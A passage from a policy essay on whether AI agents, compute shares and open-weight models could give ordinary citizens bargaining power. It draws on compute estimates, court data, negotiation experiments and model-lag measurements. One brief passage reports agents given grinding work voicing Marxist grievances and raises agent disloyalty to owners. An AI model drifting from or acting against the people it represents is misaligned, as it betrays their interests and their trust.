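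minutes of agent work per person per day = 1,440 × *T* / (*N* × *r*)

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Leading agents write about 100 tokens a second, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). The value of *T* depends heavily on how much the AI has to read as it works. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated it for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, assuming that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model.

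| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | *T*, Blackwell chips only | Agent time per person per day, end of 2025 | Rough figure for all AI chips, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 35 minutes | 5 hours |
| 25,000 (lighter agent work) | 6 billion | 11 minutes | 1½ hours |
| 128,000 (heavier agent work) | 500 million | 53 seconds | 7 minutes |

The last column multiplies the one before it by 2.5, because Blackwell chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's supply, and then by 3.4, Epoch AI's estimate of a year's growth. The result is generous, because older chips are less efficient and the calculation leaves no chips for training new models or anything else.

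An equal share at the end of 2026 would therefore give each person between seven minutes and an hour and a half of agent work a day. In seven minutes, an agent writing at that speed produces more than 30,000 words, counting its working notes. That might well be enough to contest a tax bill, but Ben could not run a bookkeeping business on it. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a much lower total of 6.8 million AI workers on a 40-hour week in early 2026, which works out to about 17 seconds a day per person.

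South Korea's scheme allows a similar calculation for one country. The government planned to give each operator 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Nam reports that one such chip can write about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. With three operators, that makes about 13,000 tokens a day per resident, or a little over two minutes of agent work. This may be plenty for a chatbot, since Nam calculates that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day if each asked four short questions. The operators also have to add their own investment. But the government wants to start giving every Korean a personal agent in 2027, and an agent could do little in two minutes a day.

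These shares would grow with the supply of chips. If the supply multiplied by 3.4 each year, seven minutes would become nearly five hours by the end of 2029, though people would probably switch to larger models and get less time. People could also pool their shares. Ten thousand people with seven minutes each could keep about fifty agents working day and night.

### Running the model oneself

Someone who cannot afford a suitable computer can still download an open-weight model and run it on a rented one. The developer cannot withdraw or change the downloaded file. If the rental company ends the contract, the user can take the file, along with any improvements, to a competitor. One company's threat to cut off service is therefore fairly weak, but a government could order every rental company in the country to refuse a customer.

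Renters also have to compete for machines. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. It expected the best AI to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models.

People who own their machine don't have to rent from anyone, but a large model is expensive to run that way. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI calculates that a data-centre rack of 72 chips can read all the weights in under a thousandth of a second, and each reading helps to write the next token for everyone using the rack. The rack therefore becomes more efficient as people join, up to about 870 at once. Ben is the only person using his machine, so he will usually have to use a smaller model than he could rent for the same money.

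Ben also needs legal protection from state interference. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a similar protection. Montana's law makes it harder for the state to take Ben's machine, but it doesn't help Anna buy one. OpenAI's "right to AI" would give her an account, though it wouldn't protect Ben's machine. Because the Montana law is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it, and Congress could override it.

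Drago and Laine would like many more people to be in Ben's position. The "diffuse" part of *The Intelligence Curse* begins with the period when people can still add something to AI's work. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to make it easy for small businesses to train models on their own local knowledge. They also support training runs spread across many owners' machines, and hope every home will eventually have an AI chip.

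Until home hardware is cheap enough, they suggest confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let customers run private work in a data centre and check that the operator cannot read or tamper with it. This would address some of the worries about rented machines, though the operator could still switch them off.

Drago and Laine also worry about price. If an AI that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, an employer may find it cheap while the worker it replaces cannot afford one. They favour open-weight models partly because competition from these models pushes prices down. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help criminals.

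In the second stage, when few people can compete with AI, each person would have an agent trained in detail on their judgement and tastes. The agent would do paid work, and the state would tax its owner on the earnings. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people remained the owners.

It is unclear why anyone would pay Anna's agent in particular. Drago and Laine answer that she knows things about her town, her trade or her customers that a company's own AI does not. Such knowledge could support many people for a while, but her advantage would shrink as companies' systems learned the same things. It would also be dangerous for someone else to control an agent that knows her so well. Drago and Laine accept that their programme is not a permanent fix. In 2025 they expected people's skills to give them an advantage for at least a few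 more years, but AI progress has sped up since then.

### If people sell their share

Altman's universal basic compute would let people resell their slice of compute, and many would be glad of the money. But control of compute could then become concentrated, just as Growiec and colleagues fear ownership of shares could. Chips and entitlements to use them have this problem, but open-weight models do not, because someone who sells a copy still has the original.

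Russia tried something similar on a large scale in October 1992, when it began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state industry. Almost anyone could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, so many families badly needed cash, and few people could judge what a share in a factory was worth. Many sold their vouchers almost at once. Traders and funds bought them in bulk, and factory managers later acquired many of their workers' shares.

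Resale only partly explains how so few people came to own so much of Russian industry. From the start, managers and workers could obtain large blocks of shares on favourable terms. Several of the best-known oligarchs gained their oil and metals companies through a separate scheme in 1995 and 1996, in which the government borrowed from banks, offered its shares in the companies as security and did not repay the loans.

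In the Czech lands, people could not sell their vouchers. From 1992, adults could buy a book of voucher points for about a week's wages and use them to bid for shares. Ownership still became concentrated, because people could hand their points to an investment fund. The entrepreneur Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university, promised to pay people ten times the price of the book after a year. Other funds made similar offers, and together the funds collected about 70 per cent of the points in the first round. Banks ran most of the largest funds, and the state still owned large stakes in the banks. Some fund managers then stripped assets from the companies at the small shareholders' expense, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling".

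The Czech experience suggests that a ban on selling compute would not keep control dispersed. If a share of compute were a nuisance to manage, people might let a company manage it in return for a monthly payment, and the company would then direct the machines. Compute does have some advantages over a voucher. It is useful immediately, it has a market price anyone can look up, and people can lease it for a month without giving it up for good.

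Even with better information, people would still be tempted to sell. Anna would have little reason to refuse an offer slightly above the market price, just as she had little reason to buy independence for her neighbours' sake. Someone who wanted control might buy a majority cheaply. Democracies ban the sale of votes for much the same reason.

But compute has many uses besides political influence, so a ban on selling it takes away more freedom than a ban on selling votes. People who were emigrating, in debt, or disliked AI would be unable to sell their shares. If the ban covered gifts, it could also stop people from transferring their shares to a trade union or a patients' group that would make better use of them. It would be hard to enforce too, because people like Ben make their living by selling their agents' work, and a company could hire a million people's agents to carry out its instructions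 without buying any shares.

A reasonable compromise would be to ban sales of the permanent share but let people lease it for a month at a time, with a limit on how much any one company could lease. A company might pay $30 a month for compute it could count on for five years, but only $25 if the holder could take it back next month, so the holder would give up $5 a month to keep that right. The right would give holders some bargaining power in a political dispute if enough of them took their compute back at once and the data centre operators allowed it.

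## How would having AI give citizens leverage?

AI can make people richer and more capable without making anyone need them or fear their refusal. If Ben's AI is good at contesting tax bills, that alone gives nobody a reason to keep him content. But a company that leases compute from Anna and a million other people does have a reason to keep them content, because it would lose the machines if they all ended their leases at once.

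In the earlier bargaining example, a ruler with an automated economy could get 95 out of 100 without the citizens. The citizens had nothing to fall back on and received 2.5. If citizens have AI, the same formula gives very different results, depending on what they can do with it.

| What the citizens have | Ruler gets alone | Citizens get alone | Citizens' share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95 | 0 | 2.5 |
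| AI that helps them at home | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| Machines the ruler needs, which they can only switch off | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| Machines the ruler needs, which they can also run themselves | 70 | 20 | 25 |

Citizens tend to get the most leverage from controlling something the ruler needs, because disruption could do great damage to an automated economy, while a home computer brings its owner only a modest benefit. Citizens who could switch off important machines but had no use for them would get nearly four times as much as citizens with helpful AI at home.

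The figure of 70 assumes that the ruler cannot take the machines. If it could take them and lose 10 to damage and unrest, its outside option would be 85, and citizens with nothing else would get 7.5. Even the owners of a valuable asset can demand little if the other side can easily seize or replace it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, told the podcast host Qureshi in December 2025 that people today have labour to sell, and that a government can lock them up but cannot use their labour without them, whereas it can take a computer and use it without its owner.

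### Selling what the AI makes

If Ben stopped working, his customers would lose their bookkeeper and the government would lose some tax. Neither would suffer much if another agent could take over the next day, and an AI that lets Ben offer cheap bookkeeping lets many other people offer it too. A government that drew a fifth of its revenue from people like him would have to take them seriously as a group, much as states once did with wage earners. But small producers could provide that much revenue only if they kept a large part of the economy when bigger firms also have AI.

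American law firms offer an early look at this kind of competition. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) found in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that demand grew faster at lower-priced firms than at the largest ones in 2025, and that firms earning less per lawyer reported using AI more. But the largest firms' revenue still rose by 13 per cent, with almost no increase in the hours they billed.

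Zhang and colleagues explain how both can happen. As cheaper firms improve, the clients who care most about price move to them. Those who stay with an expensive firm care more about its reputation or judgement, so the firm can charge them more. Much of this movement began before generative AI, so AI doesn't explain all of it. But it shows that small producers can win a lot of business without harming the strongest firms.

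### Withholding machines and data

Owners of compute could strike by refusing to let others use it. If output rose and fell with the number of chips, citizens who owned about a quarter of them could cut the ruler's 95 to roughly 70, as in the table. The effect might not last. Epoch AI estimates that the world's supply of AI compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. A ruler who lost a quarter of their chips and added new ones at that rate would replace the loss in just under three months.

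Three months of reduced output would still hurt, so the threat could win concessions. But to keep their leverage, citizens would need a share of each year's new chips rather than a single handout.

People can also withhold information that AI companies want, such as journalism, research, creative work and records of how people use their products. One person's refusal makes no difference, and most people hand over their data bit by bit in exchange for free services. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that producers pool what they have and appoint a trusted organisation to negotiate for them. The organisation could bargain over payment, how the company may use the information, and what the company must report back.

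The group would have to stop companies from getting the same material elsewhere without paying. It would also need a reasonable estimate of how much its data improves a model to tell a good offer from a bad one. Vincent and colleagues think the law may be the most basic obstacle, since competition authorities could treat such a group as an illegal cartel, and they want regulators to say clearly that it is not.

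They also argue against simply publishing everything. Anyone can read a public archive, but those with the most capital can do the most with it, so openness may widen the gap. They also worry that open models may not spread power much if the best closed models stay ahead or if making money from an open model takes a lot of capital.

They report no trial of this proposal, but it does identify something the companies would lose. A data strike is weaker than a labour strike, though, because a newspaper that withdraws its archive cannot remove what models have already learned from it. Companies can also do without some sellers, since one paper's report of an election result is about as useful as another's. People would probably have the most leverage over information that nobody has collected yet, such as the detailed health records that Vincent and colleagues mention. A government that paid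 people a data dividend, as South Korea's president has suggested, would be buying records of this sort, but people could bargain over the price only if they could refuse together.

### Needing less from other people

AI could also help people do for themselves what they now get from an employer, a professional or the state. Going to court without a lawyer is the best-documented example. For about two decades, people represented themselves in roughly 11 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. It rose most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in specialised fields such as patents.

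Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so it is hard to prove that chatbots caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues compared prisoners, who generally have much less access to chatbots, with other litigants across 89 court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among the non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. Shah and Levy ran a sample of complaints, the documents that start a case, through an AI-text detector, which flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. These findings make it likely that AI explains a good part of the rise.

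Lawyers do not seem to have lost much. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, which suggests many of the new litigants would otherwise have taken no legal action. If citizens need less help, the government may just save money.

Self-sufficiency makes threats less frightening. Anna would worry less about losing her monthly payment if AI and some equipment let her cover half her needs. In the bargaining example, if citizens could produce 20 alone while the ruler still got 95, they would be better off living apart than accepting a deal worth less than 20. But the ruler would lose little if they left, and if it later wanted their land or electricity, it would have no economic reason to leave them in peace.

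### Going to court and watching officials

Suppose a landlord owes Anna $8,000. A lawyer would charge $6,000 and give her a 60 per cent chance of getting the money back, so hiring one would lose her $1,200 on average. Without a lawyer she has a 30 per cent chance, worth $2,400, but preparing the case would take $3,500 worth of her time. She therefore drops the matter, as the landlord expected. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to $500, suing is worth $1,900 to her on average, and the landlord can no longer count on her giving up.

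This is real leverage, and the court figures contain some evidence of it. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before the spread of AI to more than 900 by mid-2025, mainly because more people were representing themselves. The share of cases that settled rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent.

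AI may not improve self-represented plaintiffs' chances in court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more legal authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. This does not prove that AI made the complaints worse, because these plaintiffs may have had weaker cases to begin with. Cohen-Sasson also found that more of them appeared to be suing for the first time.

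In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, almost 92 per cent of landlords had lawyers, while about 14 per cent of tenants did, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half the tenants never filed an answer. Stanford researchers are working with the court on an AI tool that helps staff spot legal errors before the court rules against an absent tenant, and another that directs people to legal help. They have not yet published results from either.

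An Arizona trial of a self-help website without AI suggests that such tools can leave some people worse off. Tenants got a link to a site where they could follow their case, look up possible defences and fill in court forms automatically. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) reports that the site did not improve attendance or results overall, and that Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive an eviction order. The researchers suspect that some tenants who would otherwise have paid or settled contested their cases and lost, and that landlords retaliated.

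Lynn White, a Californian tenant who was behind on her rent, lost a jury trial, then used ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity to prepare an appeal and overturned her eviction, according to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*. The chatbot had pointed to possible procedural errors by the judge. We can't tell from one case how often this works. Besides advice, White also needed a higher court that was willing to overrule the first one.

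Officials can be harder to challenge than landlords, partly because few people have time to follow what officials do. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) imagines giving everyone an AI delegate that would follow council and school-board meetings, claim benefits its owner had overlooked, comment on proposed regulations and keep track of elected representatives between elections. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help people and institutions understand politics and contest power. He does not expect these tools to resolve conflicts over values.

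Some evidence suggests that closer scrutiny would help. Hall cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that heavier coverage left voters better informed and led to harder-working legislators. But those voters could vote their legislators out. An official who faces no election, independent court or ambitious rival may lose nothing when Anna's delegate catches him doing something wrong.

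Farrell makes a similar complaint in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He argues that many proposals for AI and democracy are ways of finding out what the public thinks, whereas real democracy is a struggle over power and resources. Leaders who consult a representative group of citizens can ignore any conclusions they find inconvenient.

AI delegates are not yet reliable. When Hall tested AI on shareholder votes, its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. Agents given repetitive, grinding work more often began to voice Marxist grievances, a problem if they are supposed to hold their owners' views. Hall also asks what would happen if someone told an agent to file a complaint against the company that made its model. He wants agents to have something like a lawyer's duty of loyalty, with technical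 checks that would reveal a breach. Disloyalty is less of a risk for Ben, who runs his own copy of a model, than for Anna.

### Organising ten thousand neighbours

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy, but it is rarely easy for thousands of people to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects personal AI agents to remove most of that difficulty. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and give the factory a single price for accepting the pollution. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, compares this to a digital union.

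The factory's loss depends on who holds which rights at the start. Suppose that the extra pollution would do $500 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $5 million in all, and would earn the factory $3 million. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them more than it would earn, so it does not expand. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can still stop it by paying it at least $300 each. As long as bargaining itself costs little, the pollution is prevented in both cases.

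Krier accepts this, and regards the starting rights as a constitutional choice to be made through law and democratic politics. Agents can therefore help people combine whatever leverage they already have, such as a legal right, a vote or a share of the machines. If none of the 10,000 has anything the factory needs, organising them gives them little to bargain with.

One resident could also hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that each person privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn these figures into one offer that pays everyone at the same rate, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This works best if the group can hold members who wanted more to the deal, since otherwise a single refusal could block it. He also suggests taxing the values people claim, which would make it expensive to keep claiming enormous sums.

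Krier acknowledges that a government could break its deals, just as it could stop paying a guaranteed income. He hopes that public records of every deal would make breaking one politically damaging, and that AI auditors would help expose corruption. Such records and audits would help where voters and courts can already punish a government, but they would not replace those voters and courts.

Krier proposes including poorer people through "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. The state would pay generously for help with legal problems or democratic decisions, but not for arguments over parking. He also considers giving everyone a basic allocation of compute to use as they like, so that officials wouldn't have to decide whose needs are essential.

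People have only begun to try such things. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Habermolt, which its builders call the first public platform of its kind. On Habermolt, an agent learns a person's views, discusses an issue with other people's agents, and returns to the person for correction. This could help a large group discover what it agrees on, though nobody has to act on the result. In one of Hall's experiments, AI agents with different goals tried to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

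Hadshar is more hopeful about what easier coordination could do while most people each still have a little power. A majority that could organise quickly might push for its interests far more effectively than in the past. But she points out that people planning a coup could use the same tools.

### Surveillance, propaganda and floods of letters

Software that helps citizens find 10,000 people who would oppose a factory can also find those people for the factory's owner or the police. Computing has always helped both sides. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, observe that the tools that support democratic communication are also among the most sophisticated instruments of coercion ever made. If Anna's agent runs on a company's servers, the government may be able to demand the company's record of her opinions and allies without her knowing.

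The powerful can also use AI to change what people want. Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, but whose political parties use biased AI systems run by large technology companies to help choose candidates. The candidates compete over the size of state handouts while a small group decides everything else. AI can also give people odd advice without anyone intending it. Hall and his colleagues found that models in Japan steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than they could read the established newspapers.

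AI advocacy tools are already causing trouble for public consultations. Planning Magazine reports that in June 2025, the air-quality board for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. The agency had estimated that the rule would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, a campaign using the AI advocacy platform CiviClick sent the agency more than 20,000 messages. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

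CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that when staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written. CiviClick's chief executive said the volume came from contacting over half a million people, Government Technology reports. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* quotes the Los Angeles Times as concluding that the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board. The gas company and several business groups also opposed the rule, so it might have failed anyway. But the campaign suggests that AI can make organising effective for whoever pays for it, whether or not the people it claims to represent agree.

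Honest users can overwhelm officials too. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that researchers have identified 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in information requests, planning objections or legal claims. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, warns in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that requests written with AI can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. By mid-2025, self-represented cases in American federal courts were generating more than two and a half times as many early filings and orders per court as before AI, and only Congress can add permanent judges to handle the extra work.

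Each message also becomes less informative when officials receive many more of them. One reader of Krier's essay objected that some of the burdens he wants to remove are useful, because people who take them on show that they care. An official who received a hundred handwritten letters used to know that a hundred people had each spent part of an evening writing. If agents can write the letters without any effort from the senders, officials may stop counting them and pay more attention to people who attend hearings in person, which Anna's agent cannot do for her.

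## Does an AI help if the other side has a better one?

Ben's agent might do well against a tax official who works without AI. If the tax office then gets a better agent, he could lose much of that advantage, even though his own agent is as good as before.

### Access, quality and number

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates unequal access to AI agents from differences in their quality and in how many each person can run. For access, Anna needs permission to use a model, but she must also be able to afford the agent and give it instructions, and the agent must be able to reach the systems she needs. If her bank and the benefits office don't let it log in, it can advise her but can't act for her there.

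An agent's quality includes its speed, reliability and temperament as well as its intelligence. An aggressive agent may negotiate well but be terrible at customer service. The number of agents also matters, because someone who runs a thousand of them is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a better tool.

Many weak agents can sometimes match a stronger one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared what models cost on computer-security tasks that they could all solve reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as 44 with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had only a 5 per cent chance of solving some harder task, and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once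 in 44 tries about 90 per cent of the time.

In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Sharp and colleagues note that adding similar agents helps less and less. Repeated attempts also help only when a failure does little harm and success is easy to recognise. Ben can test 44 versions of a program and keep the one that works, but he can make only one opening offer for a house.

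### Stronger and weaker agents in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment on what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Each participant had $100 to spend and told Claude, Anthropic's AI, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting the participants.

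Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods in only one of the four, an Opus-only market where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after answering a survey about all four.

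In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices, so those instructions didn't make up for a weaker model.

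People did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

If that is true more widely, a government could give everyone a mediocre agent and hear few complaints, while people lost a little money on every deal. One person would struggle to notice the loss, but a consumer group could run the same sale through several agents, much as Anthropic did, and publish the prices.

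The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers from an AI company who were trading cheap things with colleagues and had little reason to trick one another's agents. The price estimates come only from completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also didn't run a market where people bargained for themselves, so we know that Haiku's users did worse than Opus's users, but not whether they would have done better without an agent.

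### When a weak agent is worse than none

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, give some reason to worry about facing a better AI. They had nine models from several companies negotiate simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget that was sometimes generous and sometimes too low for any sensible deal.

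Some of the weaker buying agents made mistakes that few people would make. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did so in less than 2 per cent. Several agents told the seller their budget and then accepted a price above the listed one, which left their owners worse off than if they had paid the listed price. An agent therefore has to reach some minimum quality before it is worth giving to anyone.

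Zhu and colleagues also measured how facing a better agent affects the price. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, prices were 1 to 2 per cent higher when a weaker model represented the buyer and 7 to 14 per cent lower when a weaker model represented the seller. The sellers' larger loss matters because citizens who rely on AI for bargaining power would often be sellers: Ben sells bookkeeping, and Anna might lease out her share of compute. In Anthropic's office market, though, having the weaker model hurt buyers and sellers about equally, so we can't be sure that sellers generally lose more.

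The simulation had no real buyers, and the price comparison covers only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. One of the weak models, GPT-3.5, was about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, a much wider gap than most people need to face today.

Buyers may have lost so little because every product had a listed retail price. An agent that knows the usual price of a new phone can't overpay by much. A broken bike has no usual price, so the price depends more on who haggles better.

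### How far behind is the public?

Frontier lag is the delay between anyone first having an AI capability and the public getting it. Anyone who can pay for a subscription can use very good closed models, which run on their developers' servers and on their developers' terms. People who want an AI that nobody can withdraw need open weights, and they have to wait longer than subscribers for the same capability.

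Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise on, and because AI companies don't always release their best systems.

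The lag also depends on the task. On AISI's short security tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a broader set of tests and put the same model about eight months behind.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much stronger open-weight model. On 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot itself, it beat the closed model Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed, reporting that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking, but Opus 4.8 was older than Fable 5 and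 no longer the best closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones in visual reasoning as of September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October.

Kimi K3 is far too large for Ben's home computer, and the smaller models he can run are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a high-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

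Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, which can be used to roughly compare these lags with the gap in the office market. Opus 4.5 scored about 7 points more than Haiku 4.5, and in early 2026 the best closed models scored on average 8 points more than the best open-weight ones. By this measure, a person with the best open-weight model negotiating with a company that had the best closed one would have been at a similar disadvantage to Haiku's users, although the score does not measure negotiating skill.

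### Who has the chips

The public is much further behind in compute than in models. Five American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips. Published figures mostly break compute down by company, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest belongs to states or to ordinary people. The public's share is probably very small.

South Korea's free AI service shows how small a public scheme can be. The government planned to supply chips equivalent to fewer than 2,000 of Nvidia's H100s in total. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

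Chips are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anna can get more done, but so can everybody else. A company with a thousand times as much compute as she has will keep that lead if both amounts grow by the same factor.

### What a six-month lag means

The testing organisation METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. A lag of *L* months then corresponds to a gap of

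gap in task length = 2^(*L* / 3.6)

With a lag of six months, the better model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a model six months behind would reach about eight and a half hours.

| Lag | Who might face it | Gap in task length | Horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Users of the best open-weight model, on Epoch AI's general score | 2.2 times | 12½ hours |
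| 6 months | The same users, on Epoch AI's stricter test | 3.2 times | 8½ hours |
| 8 months | Users of DeepSeek V4-Pro, on CAISI's tests | 4.7 times | 6 hours |
| 12 months | Someone with a good gaming computer, at the upper end of the estimate | 10 times | 2¾ hours |

The table is only a rough guide, because it applies METR's growth rate to lags that other organisations measured on other tests. The ratios are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put the ratio for a six-month lag between 2.9 and 3.6. But one possible error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

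A fixed lag matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, a model six months behind would handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If it doubled every four months, the same model would handle tasks only about a third as long. So if progress sped up, the public could fall further behind in what its models can do even if the delay in getting them stayed the same.

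Task length doesn't measure power, though, and a threefold gap can make no difference or decide the outcome. If a tax appeal takes a skilled person three hours, both an 8-hour model and a 27-hour model can probably handle it, and the longer horizon may add nothing. But if finding a flaw in the tax office's software takes 20 hours, the 27-hour model might find it, while the 8-hour model would usually fail.

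METR's headline measure also relies on tasks with answers that can be checked, while much of politics and business depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company with the best AI may therefore have a smaller lead in deciding what to do than in writing the software to do it. Time horizons also don't measure either side's money, legal rights or friends in government.

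### Is good enough enough?

In the passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI argued that people can take part in the economy without the most powerful models, but it also called for AI that gives people "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes". Influence is partly relative, so if two groups want opposite things from a city council, better AI for both won't let both win.

A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that strictly controlling the top models while giving everyone else less powerful systems would suit OpenAI, because it could control the frontier and smaller companies would operate below it. That may be true, but whether less powerful systems would be enough for most people is a separate question.

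Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough tier" of agents to handle most basic uses, and they discuss giving everyone a right to an agent of sufficient quality even if other people have better ones. But they stress that agents will compete directly, so the user with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. Societies already let rich people hire better lawyers, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether we should judge unequal agents by the same standard or a stricter one, since an agent can act on its own and its owner can run many copies.

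The two positions fit different activities. Some tasks have a fixed standard, and anyone whose AI meets it succeeds, however good other people's AI is. Others are contests. A common model of contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives the chance of winning for a side with strength *a* against an opponent with strength *b*:

chance of winning = *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

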